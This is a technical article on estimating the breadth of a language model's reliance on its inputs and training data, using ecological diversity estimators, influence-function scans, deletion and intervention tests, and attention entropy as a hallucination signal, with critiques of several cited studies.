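| 100 random deletions from a text | All possible deletions | The score of each sentence |
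| Influence scores for some training documents | The whole training set | Documents outside the scan |
| The main source behind each of 100 answers | The sources behind all answers | Sources that haven't come up yet |

Ecologists' formulas for unseen species apply only to the last row, where each answer is one draw and a source can come up once, twice or never. With the 200 prompts, each attention row's breadth is exact, so the average has random error but isn't systematically too low. With random deletions from a 300-sentence contract, you know all 300 categories but are uncertain about their scores, and more deletions would reduce that uncertainty.

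The top weights in a log aren't a random sample, but you can often use them to calculate limits for the full row. Suppose a log contains the ten largest weights from a row of 1,000 tokens, and each is 0.08. The other 990 weights add up to 0.20. The effective number at order 1 is highest if these weights are all equal, which gives 41. None of them can be above 0.08, so the effective number is lowest if two are 0.08, a third is 0.04 and the rest are zero, which gives 12.9. Rescaling the ten logged weights to add up to one gives 10, which is below the lower limit.

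### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The plug-in estimate is calculated by putting the sample's shares straight into the formula. It tends to be too low because the sample usually misses some categories and because chance makes the sample more uneven than the population. If you roll a fair die six times, you will see about four different faces on average, and even 600 rolls will rarely give exactly 100 of each.

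The error is largest at low orders, where rare categories count most. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a hypothetical community in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals, and 100 others make up 0.05% each. Suppose that a survey gets the proportions of the three common species right but finds none of the rare ones:

| Order q | Whole community | Three common species only | Error |
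|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 3 | −97% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −32% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | −10% |

Incomplete samples therefore distort richness more than the other indices. Richness is also one of the measures Estève and colleagues found most often in language research.

### Corrections for one invented sample

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions from an archive of several thousand documents. An auditor picks 100 questions at random and removes documents one at a time to find which one mattered most to each answer. Forty different documents come up, twenty of them once, ten twice and ten six times. The plug-in estimates are 40 documents at order 0, 29.7 at order 1 and 23.8 at order 2. The auditor wants the figures for all the questions employees ask.

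The Miller–Madow correction adds a fixed amount to the entropy. With S categories seen in n draws, the corrected entropy is

H + (S − 1)/(2n)

Here the correction adds 39/200, or 0.195 nats. Since *e* to the power of 0.195 is 1.215, the effective number rises by about 21%, from 29.7 to 36.1. The formula requires the true number of categories, which the auditor doesn't know, so using 40 probably makes the correction too small.

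At order 2, the Hill number is one divided by Simpson's concentration, the probability that two random draws belong to the same category. The plug-in estimate of this probability is too high because it includes pairs in which a draw meets itself. The unbiased estimator leaves these pairs out. If x₁, x₂, … are the counts, it is

(x₁(x₁ − 1) + x₂(x₂ − 1) + …) / (n(n − 1))

Documents that came up once add nothing, those that came up twice add 2 each, and those that came up six times add 30 each. The total is 320, and dividing by 100 × 99 gives 0.032 instead of 0.042. The effective number rises from 23.8 to 30.9. (Only the probability is exactly unbiased, because taking the reciprocal reintroduces some error.)

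For richness, Chiu and Chao give a formula called Chao1, which estimates the number of unseen categories from the rarest ones seen. Write f₁ for the number of categories seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice. The estimate of the total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

To see why this works, suppose every rare document has the same small share, so each comes up λ times on average in 100 questions. The numbers of documents that come up zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Twenty documents came up once and ten came up twice, so λ must be 1, and about twenty documents never came up. The formula gives 19.8 unseen documents and a total of about 60.

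If the rare documents have different shares, even more of them are probably missing, because those with the smallest shares are the easiest to miss. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound for the expected total. *Monitoring recovery of tree diversity during tropical forest restoration* applied the method to yearly surveys of one-hectare plots. The estimated number of species was still rising when extrapolated to twice the sample size, so the paper reports the result only as a minimum.

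### How much of the population the sample covers

Sample coverage is the share of the whole population that belongs to categories already seen. For the auditor, it is the proportion of all questions whose main document is among the 40. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate it:

coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

Chiu and Chao describe Good's intuitive argument for the formula. If the auditor examines a 101st question and its main document is new, that document appears exactly once in the enlarged sample. The order of the questions doesn't matter, so the last question is as likely as any other to have a main document that appears only once. The chance of this is about f₁/n, or 20%, so coverage is about 80%.

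Coverage can be high even when most categories are missing. In the community with 103 species, a survey that finds only the three common ones has a coverage of 95% but finds 3% of the species. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* notes that coverage can be estimated accurately from the sample itself, while the fraction of species found usually can't, because nobody knows the true number of species. The sample still has to be large enough. If a survey contains three individuals, each from a different species, the formula gives a coverage of zero.

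The Chao–Shen estimator uses coverage to correct entropy. It first multiplies each share by the estimated coverage, which leaves room for unseen categories. It then divides each category's term in the entropy formula by the probability that a category with that share would appear in the sample. A document that came up once has an adjusted share of 0.008 and a 55% chance of appearing in 100 draws, so its term is multiplied by about 1.8. The estimator gives an effective number of 40.2. The Miller–Madow correction gives 39.9 if you use Chao1's total of 60 documents instead of the 40 seen, which suggests that 36.1 is too low.

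### A test on repeated answers

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tests such corrections on semantic entropy, which researchers use to detect likely wrong answers from language models. They ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. This measures how much the answers vary, not how widely the model uses its input, but the answers are separate samples that fall into countable categories, as the correction formulas require.

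Researchers often use only ten answers per question. If the frequencies of the meanings follow a simple Zipf distribution, in which the second most common meaning is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common, ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten answers with a reference value from 100 answers, for five models and four sets of questions. The Chao–Shen estimator had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations. On a set of biomedical questions, where the errors were generally largest, its error was 0.96 to 1.31, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for the plug-in estimate. The paper's own variant, which also uses a second network to estimate how far the answers imply one another, had an error of 0.69 to 0.83. The reference value also comes from a finite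 sample, so the true errors may be larger.

The paper defines coverage as the fraction of all categories that have been seen, but estimates it with the Good–Turing formula, which gives the fraction of the population that belongs to seen categories. The two are equal only if unseen categories are, on average, as common as seen ones. Unseen categories are usually rarer, so dividing the number of seen categories by the coverage, as one of the paper's estimators does, usually gives too low a total. For the auditor's 40 documents and coverage of 0.80, it gives 50 documents, which is below Chao1's lower bound of 60.

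### Comparing samples at equal coverage

You can compare two communities without knowing the true diversity of either by using rarefaction, which means drawing random samples from the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and averaging their diversity. In Leinster's puzzle, you would rarefy the second survey from 100 individuals to 50 and check whether it still has more than 10 species. The result depends on how many individuals of each species were counted. If 17 of the 18 species turned up once and the other 83 individuals belong to one species, a random half contains 9.5 species on average, so the second community looks slightly less diverse. If all 18 species turned up five or six times, a random half contains 17.6 on average.

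Equal sample sizes can still give an unfair comparison. *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* explains that a sample may be large enough to describe the less diverse community fully but too small for the more diverse one. Suppose one community has 10 equally common species and another has 100. Samples of 50 individuals would contain an average of 9.95 species from the first and 39.5 from the second, so the second community would look only about four times as diverse when it is actually ten times as diverse.

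Comparing the samples at equal coverage solves this. The second sample has 39.5% coverage, which the first reaches with just under five individuals. Those individuals contain 3.95 species on average, and the ratio is now exactly 10. Both counts are far below the true numbers of species, so a report should use them only for the comparison.

When shares are unequal, comparing samples at equal coverage doesn't guarantee the right ratio. The comparison works best when coverage is high, but even then the missing part may contain many items. According to the insect study quoted above, which had coverages between 98.1% and 99.9% in its 179 plots, a missing 2% can contain many species.

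### The diversity of claims made by language models

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) applied equal coverage to what language models write. They gave 27 models the same 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics, with and without passages retrieved from the web. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. The researchers then put two claims in the same category if each implied the other and calculated the Hill number of order 1.

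Every model received the same number of prompts, but a model with many rare claims would have had lower coverage, so its diversity would have been underestimated. To prevent this, they estimated each model's coverage with a refined Good–Turing formula that also uses f₂, which gives 80.2% instead of 80% for the auditor's sample. For each topic, they then reduced every model's sample to the lowest coverage of any model.

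The most diverse model, GPT-5, made effectively 2,621 different claims per topic. The baseline, the top 40 Google results for each topic, contained effectively 3,110, or 18.7% more. Newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. Retrieval added an average of 657 effective claims to the 940 that models produced from memory.

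The search results had much lower coverage than the models, so Wright and colleagues mostly left them at full size. At equal coverage, search would probably lead by more, so they call the gap a lower bound. That is right for sampling, but errors in sorting the claims could make the measured gap too large. In a check of similar claims that the sorting had left out of a category, 13.79% belonged in it. Such errors can create false singletons, which raise estimated diversity and lower estimated coverage. If web pages by many authors phrase the same claim in more ways than one model does, the errors would inflate the diversity figure for search more than the one for GPT-5.

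The coverage formula also treats each claim as an independent draw, but a single response contains dozens of claims and rarely repeats one. This probably affects the absolute numbers more than the ranking of the models, since all the models answered the same prompts.

### How concentrated is influence over training data?

The categories can also be the documents a model learned from. Researchers want to know whether an answer depends on a few of them or on many thousands. The exact test is to retrain the model without a document and measure how the answer changes, but this takes too much computation for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

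*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence is extremely concentrated in a small number of training examples. The method trains small add-ons to a model, each imitating the effect of training on one random subset of the data. It measures how each add-on changes the model's prediction on a test text, then looks for training-example scores that add up, within each subset, to the measured change. For four models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the median test text had only 53 to 56 training examples with nonzero scores, out of more than a million.

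But the method itself makes most of the scores zero. The largest setting has about 11.4 million unknown scores and only 1,000 measurements, so infinitely many lists of scores fit the data. To select one, the method penalizes the sum of the scores' absolute values (an ℓ1 penalty), which favors lists with few non-zero scores. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty enforces this sparsity.

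The method includes every training example in some subsets, so it doesn't depend on a preliminary search for candidates. But it could easily miss influence that many documents share. By the paper's rule of thumb, finding k influential examples among n takes roughly k × ln(n/k) measurements. Finding 50 would take about 617, so 1,000 measurements are enough, but finding 5,000 would take about 39,000. If 5,000 documents influenced an answer, the method could still return a list of about 50.

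There are other reasons for caution. The method's predictions of how training on different subsets would change the model had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.18 with the measured changes, though every other method compared did worse. The paper's Gini indices for the same models, between 0.988 and 0.998, are also hard to reconcile with the counts. If 54 of a million examples have non-zero scores, the Gini index must be above 0.9999 over all examples and can't exceed 0.981 over the 54 alone. On models the researchers fine-tuned with the usual smaller datasets, the median number of non-zero examples was between about 17,000 and 81,000.

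Direct scans of training documents suggest that influence is spread much more widely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how the model would change if a document had more weight in training. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of the scanned sequences had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. In a scan of five million sequences, that leaves roughly half or more of the positive influence outside the top 50,000, though some of it may be noise. The two methods' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and neither settles how concentrated influence is.

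### What a search for documents can miss

Scans with influence functions usually cover only part of the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) scored five million documents for 80 questions on each of two models. The researchers concluded that the models solve simple maths problems by combining procedures from many documents rather than looking up answers. They acknowledge that the models could instead be looking up answers in documents so rare that the sample missed them.

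This risk depends on how often the key information appears in the training data. The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens. If the full training set had a trillion (an invented figure), any given document would have a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. With 100 copies spread through the training data, the chance of including at least one would be 22%, and with 1,000 copies it would be 92%. Ruis and colleagues think rare documents are an unlikely explanation, because many of the answers were in the sample but had little influence, and documents that influenced one problem also tended to influence others of the same type. These arguments are good for common tasks such as subtraction and multiplication, but they would be weaker for an obscure fact.

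The highest influence scores in both scans follow a power law, so a few documents score far higher than the rest. A single unseen document could matter more than thousands of sampled ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* partly addresses this by fitting a curve to the scores from a modest scan and extrapolating how likely a larger scan is to find highly influential sequences. Like Chao1, this method uses what the sample contains to estimate what it lacks, but it assumes that the curve keeps the same shape beyond the sampled scores.

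Other researchers save computation by first searching for documents with similar wording and scoring only those. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once by estimated influence and once with BM25, a standard formula for matching words. For the language model OLMo2-1B, only 28% of the 100 most influential documents were among the 1,000 best matches. Chance would give 1%, so the search does find relevant documents. But an evaluator who scored only those 1,000 would miss the other 72%, and the breadth figure would describe only documents that share words with the answer.

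Anders and colleagues recommend this two-step search as a good compromise between computation and accuracy, and it probably is if you want to show a user some relevant sources. To measure breadth, you could add a random sample of the documents that the search rejected. If the search rejected 99,000 documents and a random 1,000 of them have a total influence of 0.5, all the rejected documents together have about 50, with a wide margin of error.

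When the training set is small, a study can estimate the influence of every document, so it doesn't need Chao1 to estimate how many are missing. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examines how Wikipedia edits by animal advocates affect a model. It estimated the influence of all 236 training documents and repeated this for five random training orders, which showed whether the ranking was stable. On questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were advocacy edits every time.

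### Where the estimators stop working

The corrections for unseen categories need counts of independent draws. Attribution scores are real numbers that don't give the number of times a document was drawn. You could multiply the shares by 100 and round them to get something like counts, but the 100 would be arbitrary. With 40 categories, the Miller–Madow correction would be 0.195 nats if you multiplied by 100 but 0.0195 nats if you multiplied by 1,000, although the scores would be the same.

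Scores also tend to be correlated, for example between neighboring tokens in a sentence, and they contain noise unrelated to sampling. *f-INE* (2025) measures how much each training example's influence varies across three training runs of the same model with different random seeds. The paper's method had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean) 64% lower than that of an earlier method, LESS. Results from a single training run can therefore depend heavily on the method as well as on chance. Even with real counts, false singletons can distort the estimate. If ten of the auditor's twenty singletons were mislabeled copies of common documents, correcting the labels would lower the Chao1 estimate from 60 documents to about 35.

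No estimator can recover categories that the sample contains no information about. Suppose the auditor took all 100 questions from the sales department, and every document that came up did so at least twice. The estimated coverage would be 100%, even if the engineers use a completely different part of the archive, because the formula can estimate only the coverage of further questions from the sales department.

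If you know the full list of categories, you don't need to estimate its length. An incident file with 40 sections has at most 40 that could matter, so an estimate of 60 would be wrong.

### Confidence intervals from resampling

The bootstrap is a common way to find how much a breadth figure would vary from sample to sample. It treats the sample as if it were the population and repeatedly draws new samples from it. For an AI system that answered 20 questions about each of 60 incident files, it works like this:

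1. Choose units that are plausibly independent of each other. Here these are the files, because questions about the same file are likely to give similar results.
2. Draw 60 files at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep all 20 questions with their file.
3. Recalculate the final figure from the beginning, including any pooling over heads or questions.
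4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the confidence interval.

Resampling the 1,200 questions one by one would make the interval too narrow. In the extreme case, where all 20 questions about a file give the same result, it would be about 4.5 times too narrow (the square root of 20). Wright and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by resampling their 155 topics instead of the millions of claims. But they chose most of the topics by hand, so their intervals don't show how far the results apply to topics in general.

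The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few units or when one extreme unit largely determines the result. It also makes plug-in bias worse. If you resample the auditor's 100 questions, the new samples contain 31 distinct documents on average, and none can contain more than the 40 already seen. An interval for richness would probably lie entirely below 40, while Chao1 suggests that the true number is at least 60. One remedy is to resample from an adjusted list, where the 40 documents share the estimated coverage of 80% and 20 invented ones share the remaining 20%, and then apply the same correction to each new sample as to the original.

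For influence over training data, resampling the test questions shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. It leaves out variation between training runs, which you can measure only by retraining the model.

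## Testing whether the measure tracks what the model uses

A breadth measure can use the right index, the right categories and a large enough sample, and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. You need experiments to find out whether the two are related. The table lists four kinds in a sensible order for running them, since there is little point in ruling out other explanations for a measure that fails the first test.

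| Test | What you vary | What a good measure does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted evidence | The number of passages that a question requires | Rises with that number | It stays flat, or rises when you add only filler |
| Deletion | Which passages the model can read | Gives large shares to passages whose removal changes the answer | Removing random passages does as much damage |
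| Intervention | The spread of attention itself | Changes along with what the model can do | It changes and the answers stay the same |
| Rival explanations | Nothing, but you compare cases of similar length, position and output uncertainty | Still predicts the outcome | The relationship disappears |

### Planting evidence

In a planted-evidence test, you write facts that the model can't know and hide them in a long text. Suppose you add invented running hours for eight pumps to the 40-section incident file, with each pump in a different section. One question asks for the hours of pump A, another for the total of pumps A to D, and another for the total of all eight. The file stays the same, so any change in breadth must come from the question. You then repeat one of the questions with irrelevant sections added. These are made-up results for two measures:

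| Pump records needed | Sections in the file | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 8 | 40 | 7.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 160 | 4.0 | 39 |

Measure A changes with the number of records needed, and measure B changes with the length of the file. Measure A needn't match the number of records exactly, because the model may rely on some records more than others.

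The right count can also come from the wrong passages, so you should check how much of the total share goes to the planted records. You should also check the answers, because if the model adds up only two of the four pumps, a breadth of 2 is accurate even though the question required 4. A correct total is hard to guess, so it is good evidence that the model used all four records. If the model lists the four pumps one by one, each number may draw on a single record, so you have to pool over the answer's tokens before computing breadth.

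*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* describes a case where each question needs one document. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the needed document's median share of the attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018 in six heads that specialize in retrieval. Its log-odds (the logarithm of its share divided by the share of everything else) fell by 7.94 nats. Dilution among twenty times as many documents explains less than half of that fall (3.0 nats, the logarithm of 20). The other 4.94 nats came from a drop in the needed document's score relative to the other documents' scores.

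Six other heads in the same layer act as attention sinks and gave the document the same tiny share of attention as any other, so averaging over all the heads would have hidden most of the collapse.

### Deletion tests

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common scores for deletion tests. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when you remove the passages with the largest shares. Sufficiency is how far it falls when you keep only those passages. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers instead define sufficiency as the part of the output that remains, in which case a high score is better.

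In an invented example, a model gives a recommendation a probability of 0.80, and a breadth measure gives "effectively 3 of 40 sections". Removing the top three sections lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only those three lowers it to 0.74, so sufficiency is 0.06. The figure of 3 therefore looks about right. If the probability with only those three sections had been 0.45, the model would probably have been using more of the file than those three sections.

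These scores mostly test the ranking of the sections. To test breadth, you could take many files and find the smallest number of top-ranked sections in each that preserves 90% of the recommendation's probability. A good breadth measure should be higher for files that need more sections.

Tests that remove passages in order of rank put broad attributions at a slight disadvantage. If twenty sections have nearly equal shares of the attribution, tiny errors determine their order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives this as the reason its own method, which spreads attribution more widely than the others, didn't come first in such tests. You can avoid the problem by removing random groups of sections and checking whether a group's total share predicts how much removing it damages the output.

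Invented facts, like the pump records, also keep the model from answering from memory after the source is deleted. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that answering from memory was a problem in its deletion tests.

### When deletion creates unfamiliar text

More seriously, deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If you delete everything but "gorgeous seductive" from "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the model's output may change because the remaining text is strange rather than because information is missing.

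*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how much this matters. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then did the same for 50 random sets of equal size. The "win rate" is the percentage of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

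For the film review, the model's score for "positive" was 0.78 with the full text and 0.50 with an empty one. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gave 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference. Replacing the rest instead gave 0.61, which preserves 39%. The win rate was 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

The full study covers seven language models of up to eight billion parameters and four English tasks. The largest gap between deletion and replacement was for Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews the gap usually went the other way, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review badly damages it. Llama-3.2's win rates on the reviews were 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. When both methods agree, as they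 did at about 77% for Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, they provide much better evidence together than either does alone.

The random sets were essential. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, the chosen tokens beat random ones less than half the time under deletion. Six of the 18 rates are within three points of 50% and could be chance, but the lowest is 29.5%. Raw scores can hide this problem. In a related test on the steps of a model's written reasoning, one combination had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the chosen steps beat only 19% of random ones. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* also compares its rankings with random orders. Its rankings won for 91% of outputs when it removed tokens and for 78% when it added them.

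*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when you change the input and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. For a model without such training, it helps to remove whole sections or documents, because real incident files are more likely to lack an appendix than to contain sentences missing four-fifths of their words. You can also keep the file's length constant by replacing a section with an irrelevant one of the same length.

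The deletion tests that favored contribution weights over attention weights zeroed value vectors inside each layer, so they are open to the same objection.

### Changing breadth directly

An intervention changes how widely the model attends while leaving the text alone, whereas a deletion test changes the text and lets attention adjust. Hu and colleagues used an intervention in their November 2026 study of models with 345 million parameters. With ordinary attention, entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8K tokens to 7.07 at 64K. They sharpened the attention by multiplying the queries by a slowly growing factor, which roughly halved the change.

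They also tested whether the model could still find evidence hidden in long synthetic texts. One task requires a single fact, another requires two, and the hardest requires a chain of three statements that pass a value from one variable to the next. The table gives the percentage of answers without and with sharpening in which the model predicted every token correctly. (At each step, the researchers supplied the correct tokens up to that point.)

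| Length of text | One fact | Two facts | Chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
| 64K | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |
| 128K | 0 → 98 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 6 |

At 64K, sharpening took the model from almost never finding a single fact to always finding it, without retraining. The factor at this length is only 1.21, but it has a large effect because attention weights depend exponentially on scores. If a token's score is 10 above all the others, the factor widens its lead to 12.1, which multiplies its weight relative to each of the others by *e* to the power of 2.1, or about eight. This offsets the greater length of the text, which is also eight times as long as at 8K.

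This is strong evidence that breadth can matter causally, because the text, trained weights and position encoding stayed the same. It doesn't mean that entropy has to return to its old level. Even with sharpening, the model's entropy changed by 1.31 nats between 8K and 64K. DashAttention, a sparse design, had a similar change in entropy (1.38 nats) but found a single fact in only 13% of texts at 32K and in none at 128K.

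Sharpening doesn't always work so well, either. In the test with 10,000 documents, a similar correction made the needed document's share of attention 11 times as large, but it was still below 2%. The correction raised the scores of the other documents even more.

### Steady entropy and the wrong passages

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the sparse models selected the right text. These models divide the text into blocks, and a selector ranks the blocks for each query. The table shows how often the selector ranked the block with the single needed fact first, along with the change in entropy and the percentage of correct answers. All three models use the same position encoding.

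| Model | Entropy change, 8K to 64K (nats) | Needed block first at 8K | Needed block first at 64K | Correct at 32K | Correct at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS | 0.201 | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.313 | 29% | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| DashAttention | 1.381 | 38% | 1% | 13% | 0% |

HiLS and Native Sparse Attention had almost equally stable entropy, but at 64K one ranked the needed block first for 98% of facts and the other for 10%. The ranking measure is lenient, because it counts a success if the block comes first in any layer, for any group of heads. Someone who monitored only entropy would have missed that one of the models had largely stopped finding the evidence.

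Low entropy doesn't establish that the attended positions are relevant, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) also notes. A breadth figure therefore needs a second figure, such as the share of attention that goes to passages known to matter. Those passages are known in advance only in tests that plant them, which is one reason to run such tests before relying on the measure.

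Selecting the right block may not be enough for the model to answer correctly. A version of HiLS without explicit position encoding ranked the needed block in its top eight for 96% of facts in the two-fact task at 64K, but first for only 27.5%. Its accuracy on that task had already fallen from 91% at 8K to 16% at 32K.

The way a model encodes position may also cause both changes in entropy and failures of retrieval. The researchers trained small networks to read a token's position from the model's internal vectors. In the HiLS version without position encoding, these networks did better when the model had trained for 30,000 steps than for 10,000, while the model's average accuracy at 128K fell from 42% to 1%. The model had apparently learned position patterns that don't hold in longer texts. Across three versions of HiLS, the easier it was to read positions, the more entropy changed and the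 worse the model ranked evidence. If overfitting to position causes both effects, entropy could predict retrieval failures without causing them, but three versions are too few to establish this.

An intervention can change more than attention width. In another experiment, an adjustment called YaRN raised the single-fact accuracy of models with RoPE at 16K tokens from 0% to 99% or 100%. But YaRN changes the position encoding and also sharpens attention, so the recovery can't be attributed to narrower attention alone.

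Hu and colleagues computed entropy on 100 long passages rather than on the retrieval prompts, so their results don't show whether entropy rises when a question needs three pieces of evidence instead of one. Computing entropy on those prompts would test this. Repeating the work on larger models and real documents would also help.

### Length, position and output uncertainty

If a breadth measure predicts an outcome such as errors, simpler quantities may predict it just as well. Attention entropy tends to be higher in long texts and at late positions, and long texts may also be harder to answer questions about. Attention may also spread more widely when the model's output is uncertain. The usual check is to predict the outcome from length, position and output uncertainty, then add the breadth measure and see how much the predictions improve on new cases.

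*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (May 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let only some tokens of each response update the model. Training on a random 20% of tokens gave 42.6% correct answers, compared with 43.6% when training on all of them. Training on only the tokens with the lowest attention entropy (anchors) was stable but gave weaker results on the hardest problems. Training on only those with the highest (explorers) collapsed in five of eight runs.

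The researchers then tested whether simpler properties could produce the same contrast:

- **Position.** Training on the first 20% of each response taught the model almost nothing. The last 20% worked better but stayed well below full training. Neither resembled training on anchors or explorers.
- **Output uncertainty.** They computed the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token. Over 97,995 tokens, its correlation with attention entropy was −0.19, so each explains less than 4% of the variance in the other.
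- **Size of the training signal.** They selected the tokens that contributed most or least to the training loss. This mainly separated tokens that taught the model something from tokens that taught it almost nothing.

Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" tended to have uncertain predictions and narrow attention, while "divide" and "minus" were easy to predict but had broad attention. Overall, broader attention went with slightly less uncertainty in this model, but the relationship was weak, so broad attention was not a reliable sign of doubt.

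The position check is cruder because it covers only the two ends of a response, and there are many other possible patterns. In an example from the paper, attention entropy rises whenever a new calculation begins, so some explorers may be tokens at the start of a step.

The researchers also weighted every token by its attention entropy, favoring low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later. The average score on four sets of maths problems rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, and to 37.4% when they took the entropy from an earlier layer. The reverse schedule averaged 36.9%, though it did much worse on problems from the AIME, a hard competition (3.8% against 9.8%). Because opposite schedules gave nearly the same average, part of the gain may come simply from varying the weights. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens would test this. The experiment also changes how much a token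 counts in training, not how widely it attends, so at best it shows that entropy is useful for training.

### Attention entropy as a hallucination signal

Several studies propose attention entropy as a warning sign of hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. They usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers have entropies of 5 and 3, and three right answers have 4, 2 and 1, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

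In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem was wrong. On 254 competition problems, the classifier had an AUC of 0.582 using three features of the model's output, such as its average uncertainty, and 0.658 using four features of its attention. This gain was the largest of three. On easier school problems, with a smaller model, the AUC rose only from 0.690 to 0.699.

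An overseer couldn't tell from this result whether broad or narrow attention signals errors. In the classifier, a high maximum entropy raised the predicted chance of an error, but a high average entropy lowered it. The two features are probably correlated, and a classifier can give correlated features opposite signs even if each would have the same sign on its own.

The maximum is also linked to length, because a longer solution has more steps at which entropy can peak and more text over which attention can spread. If the model writes more on hard problems and gets more of them wrong, the maximum will predict errors whether or not breadth matters. More and Pawar report no baseline that uses length.

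The sample is also small, at 254 problems, so an AUC of this size is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the gain. The paper gives a much narrower interval for the gain, 0.057 to 0.095, but that interval comes from 50 splits of the same problems, which aren't independent tests.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found a much stronger signal on one dataset, HaluEval-QA. Each item has a question, a passage with the relevant facts, and either a correct or a made-up answer. Aiersilan ran three models on 400 items and computed the attention entropy of the answer's last token. First-layer entropy was higher for made-up answers and separated them from correct ones with an AUC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.902 and 0.866 for the other two models.

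The effect didn't carry over to three datasets without passages. AUCs there ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, even though Aiersilan reports only the best of three layers for each. The benchmark also supplied the answers, so the result doesn't show that entropy would detect errors in answers a model writes itself.

Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. That makes it odd that the signal is strongest in the first layer, where the last token's query comes from that token alone because no information from the rest of the answer has reached it yet. Its entropy can depend only on which token it is, its position and the tokens before it. A head might detect that the last word also occurs in the passage, a crude check for overlap. But the signal might also come from the format of the answers. Correct answers in HaluEval-QA are often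 just a name, while many made-up ones are full sentences, so the entropy may partly reflect whether an answer ends in a name or a period. You could test this by comparing answers of similar length that end in the same kind of token.

### Length as a rival

Response length is a strong baseline for any hallucination detector. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the average length of several answers to the same question did as well as or better than two sophisticated detectors on multiple datasets. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which studied models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length had an AUC of 0.843, and adding three other features raised it to just 0.858.

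Some detectors pass a length check. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four groups by length and reports its detector's AUC for each. The four values lie between 0.955 and 0.980, so length can't explain much of the result. The AUC fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, but that figure is based on only 31 cases. Studies of attention entropy could easily include the same breakdown by length.

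*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that attention was spread more widely over the picture for hallucinated words than for correct ones. A longer answer doesn't raise the maximum entropy of this attention, because the number of image patches stays the same. But the paper also reports that attention to the picture fades as the answer goes on, so a fair test would compare hallucinated and correct words at similar positions in the answer.

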